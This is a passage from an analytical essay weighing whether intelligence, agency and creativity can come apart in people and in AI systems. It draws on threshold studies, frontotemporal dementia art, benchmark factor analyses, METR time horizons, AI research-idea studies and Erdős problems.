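Producing ideas plausibly takes less intelligence than producing original ones, so different breakpoints don't refute the hypothesis, but they make it less useful, because "up to a point" could mean almost anywhere. In *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, Baoguo Shi and colleagues studied 568 Chinese children and found breakpoints at IQs of about 109 and 117. Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* that recent studies using segmented regression have found different breakpoints.

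Older studies divided people at an IQ of 120 and compared the correlations in the two groups. This can produce an apparent threshold where none exists. Suppose creativity rises with IQ in a straight line across the whole range, with a correlation of 0.25 in the whole population. The correlation would be about 0.21 among people below 120 and about 0.10 among people above it, because people in the top group differ less from each other in intelligence. Segmented regression avoids this problem because it compares slopes, which don't depend on how much IQ varies within each group.

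Kim's meta-analysis found correlations between IQ and creativity scores of 0.235 below an IQ of 120 and 0.201 above it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Weiss and colleagues applied three methods, including segmented regression, to samples of 456 and 438 people. They found no threshold and recommended abandoning the threshold hypothesis.

Their samples included only 47 and 43 people above the traditional cutoff. In a group of 47, a true correlation of 0.25 could easily show up as anything from about 0 to 0.5. But they also cite two studies, of 1,070 and 1,328 students, that deliberately included many gifted participants, and neither found a threshold. A universal threshold at 120 therefore looks unlikely, though intelligence might still matter less at the top for some kinds of creative work.

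### Is intelligence necessary for creativity?

The psychologist J. P. Guilford thought a high IQ was almost necessary for producing many varied ideas, but not sufficient, so highly creative people with low intelligence should be very rare, while intelligent people who aren't creative could be common. People often credit him with the threshold hypothesis, but his proposal was different because it allows intelligence to keep helping at every level.

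Necessary-condition analysis tests whether creativity requires intelligence. It plots each person as a dot on a chart, with intelligence increasing from left to right and creativity from bottom to top. If creativity requires intelligence, the top left corner should be empty. The method draws a ceiling over the dots and measures how much of the chart lies above it. A correlation instead describes the average trend through all the dots.

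In *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016) applied necessary condition analysis (NCA) to eight studies with a total of 12,255 participants. They consistently found that intelligence was necessary but not sufficient for creativity. Shi and colleagues' study of Chinese children confirmed the result, according to *New NCA paper shows again*, a news item from ERIM, the institute where the method was developed.

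The pattern also appeared in a much longer study, *Intelligence in childhood and creative achievements in middle-age* (Karwowski, Kaufman and colleagues, 2017), which compared the intelligence of people in Warsaw at age 11 or 13 with their creative achievements at 52. The correlations and segmented regressions were ambiguous, but the necessary-condition analysis was clearer.

However, the corner can be empty just because few people would be there anyway. Suppose intelligence and creativity follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.25, and nothing prevents an unintelligent person from being highly creative. Only about one person in 1,000 would then have an IQ below 85 and be in the top 2% or so for creativity. A sample of 300 would usually contain nobody like that. Even if intelligence and creativity were unrelated, we would expect only about one such person in the sample.

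Weiss and colleagues make the related criticism that the method ignores sampling error and is very sensitive to outliers, so a single highly creative person with low intelligence can change the result considerably. The large combined sample makes the pattern harder to dismiss, but "highly creative people with low intelligence are rare" is a safer conclusion than "intelligence is necessary".

The answer may also depend on the task. Dechaume, Mercier and colleagues (2024) studied 854 children, including 238 with IQs above 130, and distinguished producing many ideas from combining elements into a single creation. Children who were better at combining elements tended to score higher on two parts of the intelligence test, verbal comprehension and processing speed. A forum summary of the study, *Is Intelligence Necessary and Sufficient for Creativity?*, reports that a low IQ may be more of an obstacle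 to combining elements than to producing many ideas. If so, intelligence might be necessary for finishing a short story but not for thinking of 20 ways to begin one.

All these results are about people. They don't show that every creative process needs intelligence, and natural selection suggests otherwise.

### Creative achievement outside the laboratory

We could avoid the problems with divergent-thinking tests by looking at what people have made. In *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021) pooled 117 correlations from 30 studies. The correlation between intelligence and creative achievement was 0.16, so the two shared less than 3% of their variance. The correlation was stronger for achievement in science than in the arts.

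The difference makes sense on the working definitions, since a new theory, unlike a painting, has to solve a problem to be any good.

Achievement is also an imperfect measure of creativity, because it depends on money, luck, time and especially initiative. Someone may have brilliant ideas for novels and never write one. Initiative and intelligence are at most weakly related in the general population, so measuring creativity by finished work could make its correlation with intelligence look weaker than it is.

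Selection can also distort the figure. Nearly all professional scientists are fairly intelligent, so differences in intelligence among them might predict little about who makes the most original discoveries, even if intelligence helped them all become scientists.

### Art that appears during dementia

Illness offers a different kind of check, because it can change a person's abilities while their upbringing and education stay the same. Frontotemporal dementia damages the brain's frontal and temporal lobes and gradually affects behaviour, language or both, and a few patients start making art.

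*Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* (Didic, De Anna and colleagues, 2026) describes Patrick, a French physiotherapist whose behaviour began to change when he was 53. When he was diagnosed two years later, he was losing his knowledge of words and his ability to plan and control his behaviour, but his visual and spatial abilities were intact. He collected shells and shiny fragments from beaches and streets, and stitched or glued them onto hats, shoes and collages, which filled the house.

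If the hats were new and valuable, Patrick's creativity increased while parts of his intelligence declined. That would be hard to explain if creativity were just intelligence applied to invention. But visual art depends heavily on the abilities he kept, which weakens the evidence from his case.

It is also debatable whether the hats were creative at all. Some researchers call such work "pseudo-creative" and attribute it to repetitive or disinhibited behaviour. Didic and colleagues reply that Patrick's work was valuable partly because it was therapeutic for him. Although that is a good reason to encourage the work, it does little to show that the work was creative, since a patient might find it just as comforting to copy the same hat every day.

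In *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2023), Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues searched the records of 689 patients and found 17 (2.5%) who had started making visual art, greatly increased their output or changed their style. Only eight of the 17 had started with no previous interest in art. Seven had already shown some interest, and two were artists whose style changed.

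The 17 also scored higher on a short test of mental functioning than 51 other patients with the same types of dementia at a similar stage, averaging 27.1 out of 30 compared with 22.7. Their art usually appeared around the time of the first symptoms, before the disease had done most of its damage. These patients are therefore not good examples of high creativity with low intelligence.

With only 17 cases, the true rate among such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 4%. The rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many healthy people in their sixties take up painting. But one case would be enough to show that a combination is possible, if intelligence had clearly fallen and the work was clearly creative.

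Standard tests suggest that creativity usually declines in frontotemporal dementia. *Divergent Thinking Abilities in Frontotemporal Dementia*, a review by Fusi, Crepaldi and colleagues (2021), found a general decline in divergent thinking across the studies it covered. Patients with the form that mainly affects behaviour could still produce many ideas, but had trouble turning what they knew into original ones. The brother with three pages of café names also produced many ideas, but one of his was excellent. Patients who were losing their knowledge of words and concepts produced fewer ideas. This fits the view that invention depends on several processes, some of which also matter for intelligence.

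Fusi and colleagues also consider whether the disease increases a patient's "drive to produce" rather than their creativity. If so, the art would be evidence about agency. A patient who makes 50 hats instead of none may make a few good ones without becoming more creative per attempt. Friedberg and colleagues' criteria can't rule this out, because a patient could meet them just by making much more art than before.

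Damage to some parts of the brain may nevertheless improve performance on creativity tests. *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease* (2025) reports that patients with damage to the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, scored higher on creativity tasks, while those with damage to the side of the frontal lobe scored lower. These scores are more direct evidence than a house full of hats, because the tasks measure the quality of people's ideas as well as their urge to make things. But researchers would need to test both creativity and intelligence in the same patients, before and after the damage, to show that one had risen while the other fell.

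## Do the three rise together in AI systems?

The best AI models of 2026 solve harder problems than those of 2023, work for longer without help, and produce more work that is new and valuable. So in one sense the three attributes have risen together. This could be because they all depend on one underlying ability, or because developers have worked on all three at once. It is hard to tell which from published scores, partly because few scores measure a single attribute.

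### One main dimension, and a smaller one

If pupils who do well in physics also tend to do well in French and geography, their marks share a general factor, as scores on human intelligence tests do. This factor summarises the correlations between scores without explaining them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many there are. Every machine in a group could do a thousand things, and the group would still have no general factor if machines that were better at one task were no more likely to be better at the others.

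AI models seem to have something like a general factor. The research organisation Epoch AI collects models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Its late 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first sum, or component, captures about half of all the variance, whereas with 20 unrelated benchmarks it would capture only about 5% in a large sample. Its weights are all positive, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others.

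Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had already found positive correlations and a general factor across language models. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, because psychologists spent decades assembling tests broad enough to cover human intelligence and nobody has done the same for AI.

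The second component is much smaller, and only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. These seven benchmarks account for over 80% of its weight:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
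| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level maths problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicts simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

The four benchmarks with positive weights all involve acting over many steps, and the three with negative weights mostly involve answering questions. So once we account for a model's general level, the main remaining difference is roughly whether it is better at acting or at answering. Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and 2025 scored highest on this component, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the lowest. This means the Claude models were better at agentic tasks than their general level would suggest, but not necessarily better agents than GPT-5.

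Agentic benchmarks correlate with one another slightly more strongly than the general factor predicts. The lack of correlation between the first and second components is not evidence that agency is independent of intelligence in AI models, because the method produces uncorrelated components from any data.

Few models have scores on every benchmark in the analysis, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from models with similar results, which may make the models look more consistent than they are. The analysis also provides almost no evidence about creativity, because none of the benchmarks with large weights scores answers for novelty, and factor analysis cannot find an attribute that the benchmarks don't measure.

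### The same model in two harnesses

A model's score on an agentic benchmark depends partly on its harness. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize foundation, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the aim and then achieve it in few moves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives results for OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

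| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Extra reasoning usually raises the score a lot in the Standard harness but makes almost no difference in the other, perhaps because the model doesn't have to work out the same things repeatedly there.

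OpenAI had described a similar effect two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest that the harness matters. It isn't the only factor, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol still scored far below Astra with much the same help, even allowing for the different sets of games.

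Whether this counts as practical separability depends on whether we measure the intelligence of the model alone or of the model and harness together. Changing only the harness leaves the model untouched, so its answer to a single short question should be no better or worse than before. Its ability to pursue a goal over hundreds of moves changes enormously, so agency seems to rise while the model's intelligence stays the same. If we measure the model and harness together, some of the gain is in intelligence, because the games also test how well a player infers rules, and a player that remembers its earlier reasoning will infer them better.

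ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out part of agency. In both harnesses, the software prompts the model for another move until the game ends, so the results show how well a system pursues a goal when prompted, but little about how much it would do unprompted. Mr. M, the patient who nearly drowned in his pool, might have played quite well with his daughter beside him asking for each move.

### METR's time horizon

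The best-known measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, so the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep working.

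METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing people on a range of tasks and running the model about eight times on each one. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling of horizons about every seven months since 2019. Later models have much longer horizons than o3.

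A longer horizon could come from more skill or from more persistence. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each minute of human work, and any mistake it fails to correct ruins the task. If it never corrects its mistakes, its chance of finishing a task of *t* minutes is 0.99ᵗ, which falls to 50% at 69 minutes. Three changes to the model show how little the horizon reveals about the reason for success or failure:

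| Model | Chance per minute of failing | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes and never corrects them | 1% | 69 minutes |
| Makes half as many mistakes | 0.5% | 138 minutes |
| Makes as many mistakes but goes back and corrects half | 0.5% | 138 minutes |
| Makes no mistakes but sometimes gives up | 1% | 69 minutes |

The second model has become more skilful, while the third has become better at noticing problems and returning to them. The last model is highly skilled but lacks persistence, and it has the same horizon as the first. Researchers could distinguish them by reading the records of their attempts, but not from the horizon alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. These improvements involve both intelligence and agency.

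The original tasks used to measure the horizon also covered only software and research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. METR chooses each task for the model, so, as with ARC-AGI-3, a model could have a very long horizon without ever starting a task on its own.

### Fifty metaphors for time

Creativity is harder to score than agency because there is no list of right answers. One approach is to measure how much a model repeats itself. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. They converted the replies into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then scored how similar these were, with 1 as the highest possible score. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had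 an average similarity above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of them compared it to a river. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarities are less striking than they look. Any two replies to the same request will share a topic and a format. When they compared replies that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two or three times as often, so some repetition remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics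 they tried. They accept that the models favour one metaphor, and 80.5% of the 750 replies they sampled from 15 newer models mentioned a river.

Neither study asked people for metaphors. If 50 people were asked, many might say that time is a river, a thief or money. The models were also at a disadvantage because they generated each reply without access to their earlier ones, so they had no record of having already used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the replies more varied, so the low variety is partly due to how people use the models. Variety also isn't the same as creativity, since 50 different metaphors could all be bad.

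### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

A better test is to have experts judge the ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language technology researchers to write one research idea each, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. They rewrote all the ideas in the same style so that reviewers couldn't easily tell which ones the AI wrote. The 79 reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the researchers', though perhaps slightly less feasible.

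The system generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 5%, or 200, were not near-duplicates. The repetition can't be explained by the model starting fresh each time, because the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. The filter treated any two ideas with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates, so it may have thrown out some that were really different, but probably not most of them. Like Anna, the imaginary researcher who made up for repeating others by working hard, the system made up for a low share of new ideas with a high number of attempts.

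The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas were any good. 43 experts each took an idea at random, spent about 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers out of 10 without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
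| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure at first, and lower once reviewers saw the finished work. The final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so we can't conclude that the human ideas were better. But the AI's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on all four measures. The working definition of creativity requires value as well as novelty, so the first study overestimated how creative the system was. Even the AI's novelty score fell, presumably because reviewers could tell more easily from the finished work what was new.

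Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may well have better ideas, but the lesson about measurement still holds. Using AI reviewers instead of experts would make the problem worse. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that AI reviewers tend to focus on technical soundness and pay too little attention to novelty.

### Open problems in mathematics

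Mathematics is a stricter test, because a proof is either valid or not. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and about half are still open. For the benchmark in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

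GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved five at least once. It solved two of them every time and another two in only one of three attempts. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

These solutions are better evidence of creativity than metaphors about time. They were new, because nobody had known a solution before, and valuable, because Bloom picked only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Few human mathematicians could solve any of these problems in three days, so two solutions out of 68 is not a poor result.

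The trial also counts failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, argue that earlier announcements of problems solved by AI did not amount to a systematic study. If a company announces ten solutions without saying how many problems it tried or what the attempts cost, it has shown that its system can be creative, but not how often it is.

The number of solutions has risen quickly since then. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The list includes solutions by anyone, using any method and budget, so 17 is not comparable with Astra's two. Digi24's *Ar putea fi „cel mai important moment din istoria matematicii”* reports that OpenAI's unreleased model solved at least 372 problems, using an average of three hours of computing per solution.

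Some later claims are harder to assess. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which is important in physics, has a sound mathematical footing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. The article also describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team found that the Lean version of an earlier OpenAI proof didn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably right. In December, djbinder (2026) wrote in a forum post, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, that an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A forum post isn't enough to establish this, and even if the proof is correct, someone would have to work out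 how much of the creativity was the employee's.

A solved Erdős problem is evidence of intelligence, agency and creativity all at once, so it does little to show whether they can exist separately. The model has to solve something very hard, produce something new, and keep working for hours. Astra spent about 15 hours on each of its two solutions in the main trial. Erdős and Bloom had already decided which problems were worth working on, so Astra had less to do in that respect.

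The harness matters here too. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, according to the Russian news report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). The system runs several agents in parallel, and its most complex version coordinates them with an evolutionary algorithm. The researchers then retried the nine solved problems with a much simpler agent that only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean. It solved all of them, but at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

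### Two rejected papers

A model can use Lean to check immediately whether its proof works, but most research has no such check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents do without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

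The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on a method after five.

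When the agents' own AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of changing the approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

It isn't obvious which attribute was missing. Stopping early with money left looks like weak agency. Failing to think of a new approach looks like weak creativity, although one paper's highest mark was for originality, at 3 out of 4. Treating a small experiment as decisive is poor judgement, which is part of intelligence. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the failures reflect a lack of creativity, poor judgement, or a tendency to get locked in to an early belief.

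One could test these explanations separately by varying what an expert tells the agent. If the paper improves a lot when the expert only tells the agent to keep exploring, the agent probably lacked persistence. If the paper improves only when the expert suggests a new approach, the agent lacked ideas. If it improves when the expert just says which of the agent's existing ideas is best, the agent lacked judgement.

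The contrast with mathematics suggests that an external checker makes a large difference. In Lean, a model can try thousands of steps and rely on the software to reject the bad ones. The agents in the research study had only AI reviewers, which disagreed. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, so nobody knows whether it could have recognised a good one. Still, different models did the two kinds of work, and two papers is a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the contrast could disappear with newer models.

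### Training for everything at once

Even if future benchmarks measured each attribute perfectly, the main problem would remain, which is that developers try to improve all three at once. Customers will pay for models that can reason, act and invent, so developers give each new model more computing, more data and more training of every kind. All three scores would then rise even if the attributes were unrelated.

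Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, barely lower than the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. That seems to suggest a shared ability, but Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Comparing old and new models together is much the same mistake as comparing insects and people together. The choice of models can also be selective. When METR (2026) revised its time horizons, it covered only 14 of its 33 earlier models, leaving some out because they had been far from the frontier when released. Specialised or unbalanced models would be the most informative, but they are the easiest to leave out.

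In its discussion of the general factor, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so improving that ability improves performance on them all. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own training, and developers do all of that training. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths.

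Progress in mathematics fits either world. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that models became much better at maths as companies used maths to train them, which is what the contingent world predicts. But the Digi24 article says researchers think training on hard maths problems may also improve a model's logical reasoning and perseverance. If they are right, the same training raises both intelligence and agency, and a developer who wanted only intelligence would need another way to get it.

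Comparing a model with copies of itself would remove most of the confound. A developer could take one model and make three copies, give each the same amount of extra training of a different kind, and then test them all in the same harness. If the attributes were fully separable, the results might look like these invented ones:

| | Short maths questions answered | Long tasks finished | Good new ideas per 100 attempts |
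|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Copy trained on long tasks | 61% | 50% | 3 |
| Copy trained on maths | 75% | 21% | 3 |
| Copy trained to produce original ideas | 60% | 20% | 8 |

If intelligence, agency and creativity were deeply linked, training copies of the same model in different ways would raise all three in every copy. A partial link seems more likely. For example, training on maths might also help with long tasks, while training on long tasks might do little for maths. The model's age and its developer's budget could not explain such a result, because all the copies would have started out the same.

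In this test, a copy trained on long tasks might improve at maths just from practice, because long tasks often contain hard problems. The developer could reduce this effect by choosing long tasks with easy steps, such as booking a complicated trip. The maths questions would have to be short enough that persistence made little difference. Outside experts would have to judge the ideas after someone had tried them out. Including a task with no deadline and nobody asking for the next step would also help show which copies carried on.

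## What would each of the eight combinations look like?

If we rate systems only as high or low in intelligence, agency and creativity, there are eight possible combinations. The table gives an example of each. "High" and "low" are rough comparisons between the examples, not scores on a common scale. For instance, a bacterium has high agency compared with a calculator but very little compared with a scientist.

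| Intelligence | Agency | Creativity | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | A pocket calculator | Well attested |
| High | Low | Low | An oracle that uses only known methods | Well attested, but may be unstable |
| Low | High | Low | A bacterium | Well attested for simple agency |
| Low | Low | High | Natural selection | Disputed |
| High | High | Low | An agent that follows standard procedures | Well attested |
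| High | Low | High | A model that invents only when asked | Disputed, and may be unstable |
| Low | High | High | A young child at play, compared with an adult | Disputed, and temporary |
| High | High | High | A working scientist | Well attested |

A combination is well attested if real examples fit the working definitions without much argument. It is disputed if people who accept the definitions could reasonably put its examples in another row. It may be unstable if systems of that kind tend to turn into another kind.

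### None of the three, or only one

A calculator does nothing until someone presses a key, and it never comes up with anything new. It does beat everyone at arithmetic, which is the best argument for moving it to another row. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote a passage in which Nick Bostrom lists calculators, along with bats and chess programs, as superhuman in a narrow domain. But the working definition of intelligence requires ability across many kinds of problem, so the calculator stays in this row. Intelligence is still the attribute it comes closest to having, whereas a rock doesn't come close to having any of the three.

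Intelligence without agency or creativity would look like an oracle that can answer questions in any field as well as a good specialist, but only by textbook methods. A language model that answers one exam question at a time is similar, and so are patients like Mr. M, who can reason but start nothing unprompted. The oracle comes closer to having creativity than agency, because applying a textbook method to a new question gives a new answer. If it works out how much paint a particular bridge needs, the answer is new and useful, though not surprising. The combination may be unstable because developers have commercial reasons to let such a system act for itself.

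Some definitions of intelligence rule out the oracle. In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom (2023) defines the most basic kind of intelligence as what the mind of a rational agent yields, where such an agent chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals. On this view, the oracle either has a hidden goal, such as answering correctly, and is therefore an agent, or it isn't intelligent. The two rows with high intelligence and low agency disappear, leaving six. As with other goal-based definitions, this is a choice about words and doesn't change what the oracle can do.

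The bacterium is in the table because it pursues food all its life without being prompted. Someone who thinks its agency is too slight to count could put it with the calculator. A salmon is a clearer example of agency. It leaves the river where it hatched, spends years at sea, and then swims back upstream to breed, leaping over obstacles on the way. Nobody tells it to do this, and it would fail at most puzzles. Both the salmon and the bacterium come closer to intelligence than to creativity, since each uses information about its surroundings to steer.

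Natural selection is the most unusual entry because it isn't a mind, or even a single object. People who think creativity requires intentions will deny that natural selection is creative. Those who accept that it's creative may wonder whether it also belongs in a row with high intelligence.

### Does natural selection's filtering count as intelligence?

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby gave a reason to think so. In a passage reproduced in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), he observes that almost any puzzle amounts to picking one item from a set. A child naming an object, for example, has to select the right word from all the words there are. Ashby suggests that intellectual power may therefore be equivalent to the "power of appropriate selection". He argues that if a sealed box kept solving difficult problems correctly, we could hardly deny that it showed the behavioural equivalent of high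 intelligence.

Natural selection does well by this standard, since it can pick out a working organ from a huge number of useless arrangements. But Ashby's standard doesn't depend on how the selection happens. Two people can both find the right key in a bunch, one by looking at the lock and working out which key fits, the other by trying every key until one turns.

Some biologists think evolution does more than trial and error. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, compare it to learning, in which a system uses knowledge from past experience to direct future behaviour towards good outcomes. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, consider how this could help organisms adapt to environments their ancestors never met. Although this seems to need foresight, which natural selection lacks, they suggest that evolution may instead pick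 up regularities that past environments had in common.

Suppose, for example, that an animal has four legs, each of which can be any of ten lengths. The best length has varied from one environment to another, but equal legs have always been best. If a separate gene controls each leg, a random change to all four has a one in 10,000 chance of giving every leg the length that a new environment requires. If a single gene controls them all, the chance is one in ten. A lineage with the shared gene would therefore adapt much faster, as if it had learnt to keep its legs equal, even in an environment that required a length none of its ancestors had.

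Kouvaris and colleagues add that biologists still need to understand when selection finds deep regularities like this one and when it produces only quick fixes. *Natural Induction* argues that the ability to find such regularities may come from the network of interactions that guides an organism's development, rather than from variation and selection. On that account, natural selection may act on a system that learns while learning little itself.

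*Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) goes further and proposes a mathematical theory in which natural selection emerges from learning. But even if natural selection is a kind of learning, it need not be very intelligent, since the corridor program also learns, with only six numbers in its table.

Natural selection probably has some intelligence on the working definition, since it has solved problems as varied as flight, vision and camouflage. The case for calling its intelligence low is that it needs many generations and many failed organisms to solve them, and it cannot plan. Someone who judges only by results could fairly move it to the row for intelligence and creativity. The drawing program AARON might then replace it as the example of creativity alone, but that row would still be disputed because AARON's creativity is doubtful.

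### Two of the three

Many people do demanding jobs for years by established methods, like a locksmith who opens every lock with a technique from the manual. They have intelligence and agency but don't use much creativity at work, though they come close to it because they often have to adapt a little. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions are a less certain example. They ran their experiments by themselves but dropped their hypotheses early, and if the main problem was a lack of persistence, they belong nearer to the oracle.

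A model that invents only when asked has intelligence and creativity but little agency. According to Franceschelli and Musolesi, GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by simplifying a series of expressions and spotting the pattern behind them. Another version of the model reached the same formula and produced a formal proof. Neither version would have started work on the problem if nobody had raised it.

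But perhaps the person who posed the problem supplied the creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi write that language models' most creative outputs depend on careful prompting, and that the output tends to be bland without a specific and original prompt. They quote Einstein and Infeld, who thought that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. If they are right, some of these models should move to the row for intelligence alone. Varying the prompt would help test this. A model deserves most of the credit if it produces good new ideas when a schoolchild asks a simple question, but may deserve much less if it does so only for experts.

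This combination may be unstable because agency is easy to add to such a model. GPT-6 Astra was arguably closer to having all three attributes when it worked for hours on a single Erdős problem, though people had chosen the problem for it.

The opposite case, agency and creativity without much intelligence, is the hardest to find. A three-year-old may decide on her own that a cardboard box is a boat and the sofa an island, and spend the afternoon inventing things for pirates to do. Her games are new to her, and she values them, but her intelligence is low only compared with an adult's.

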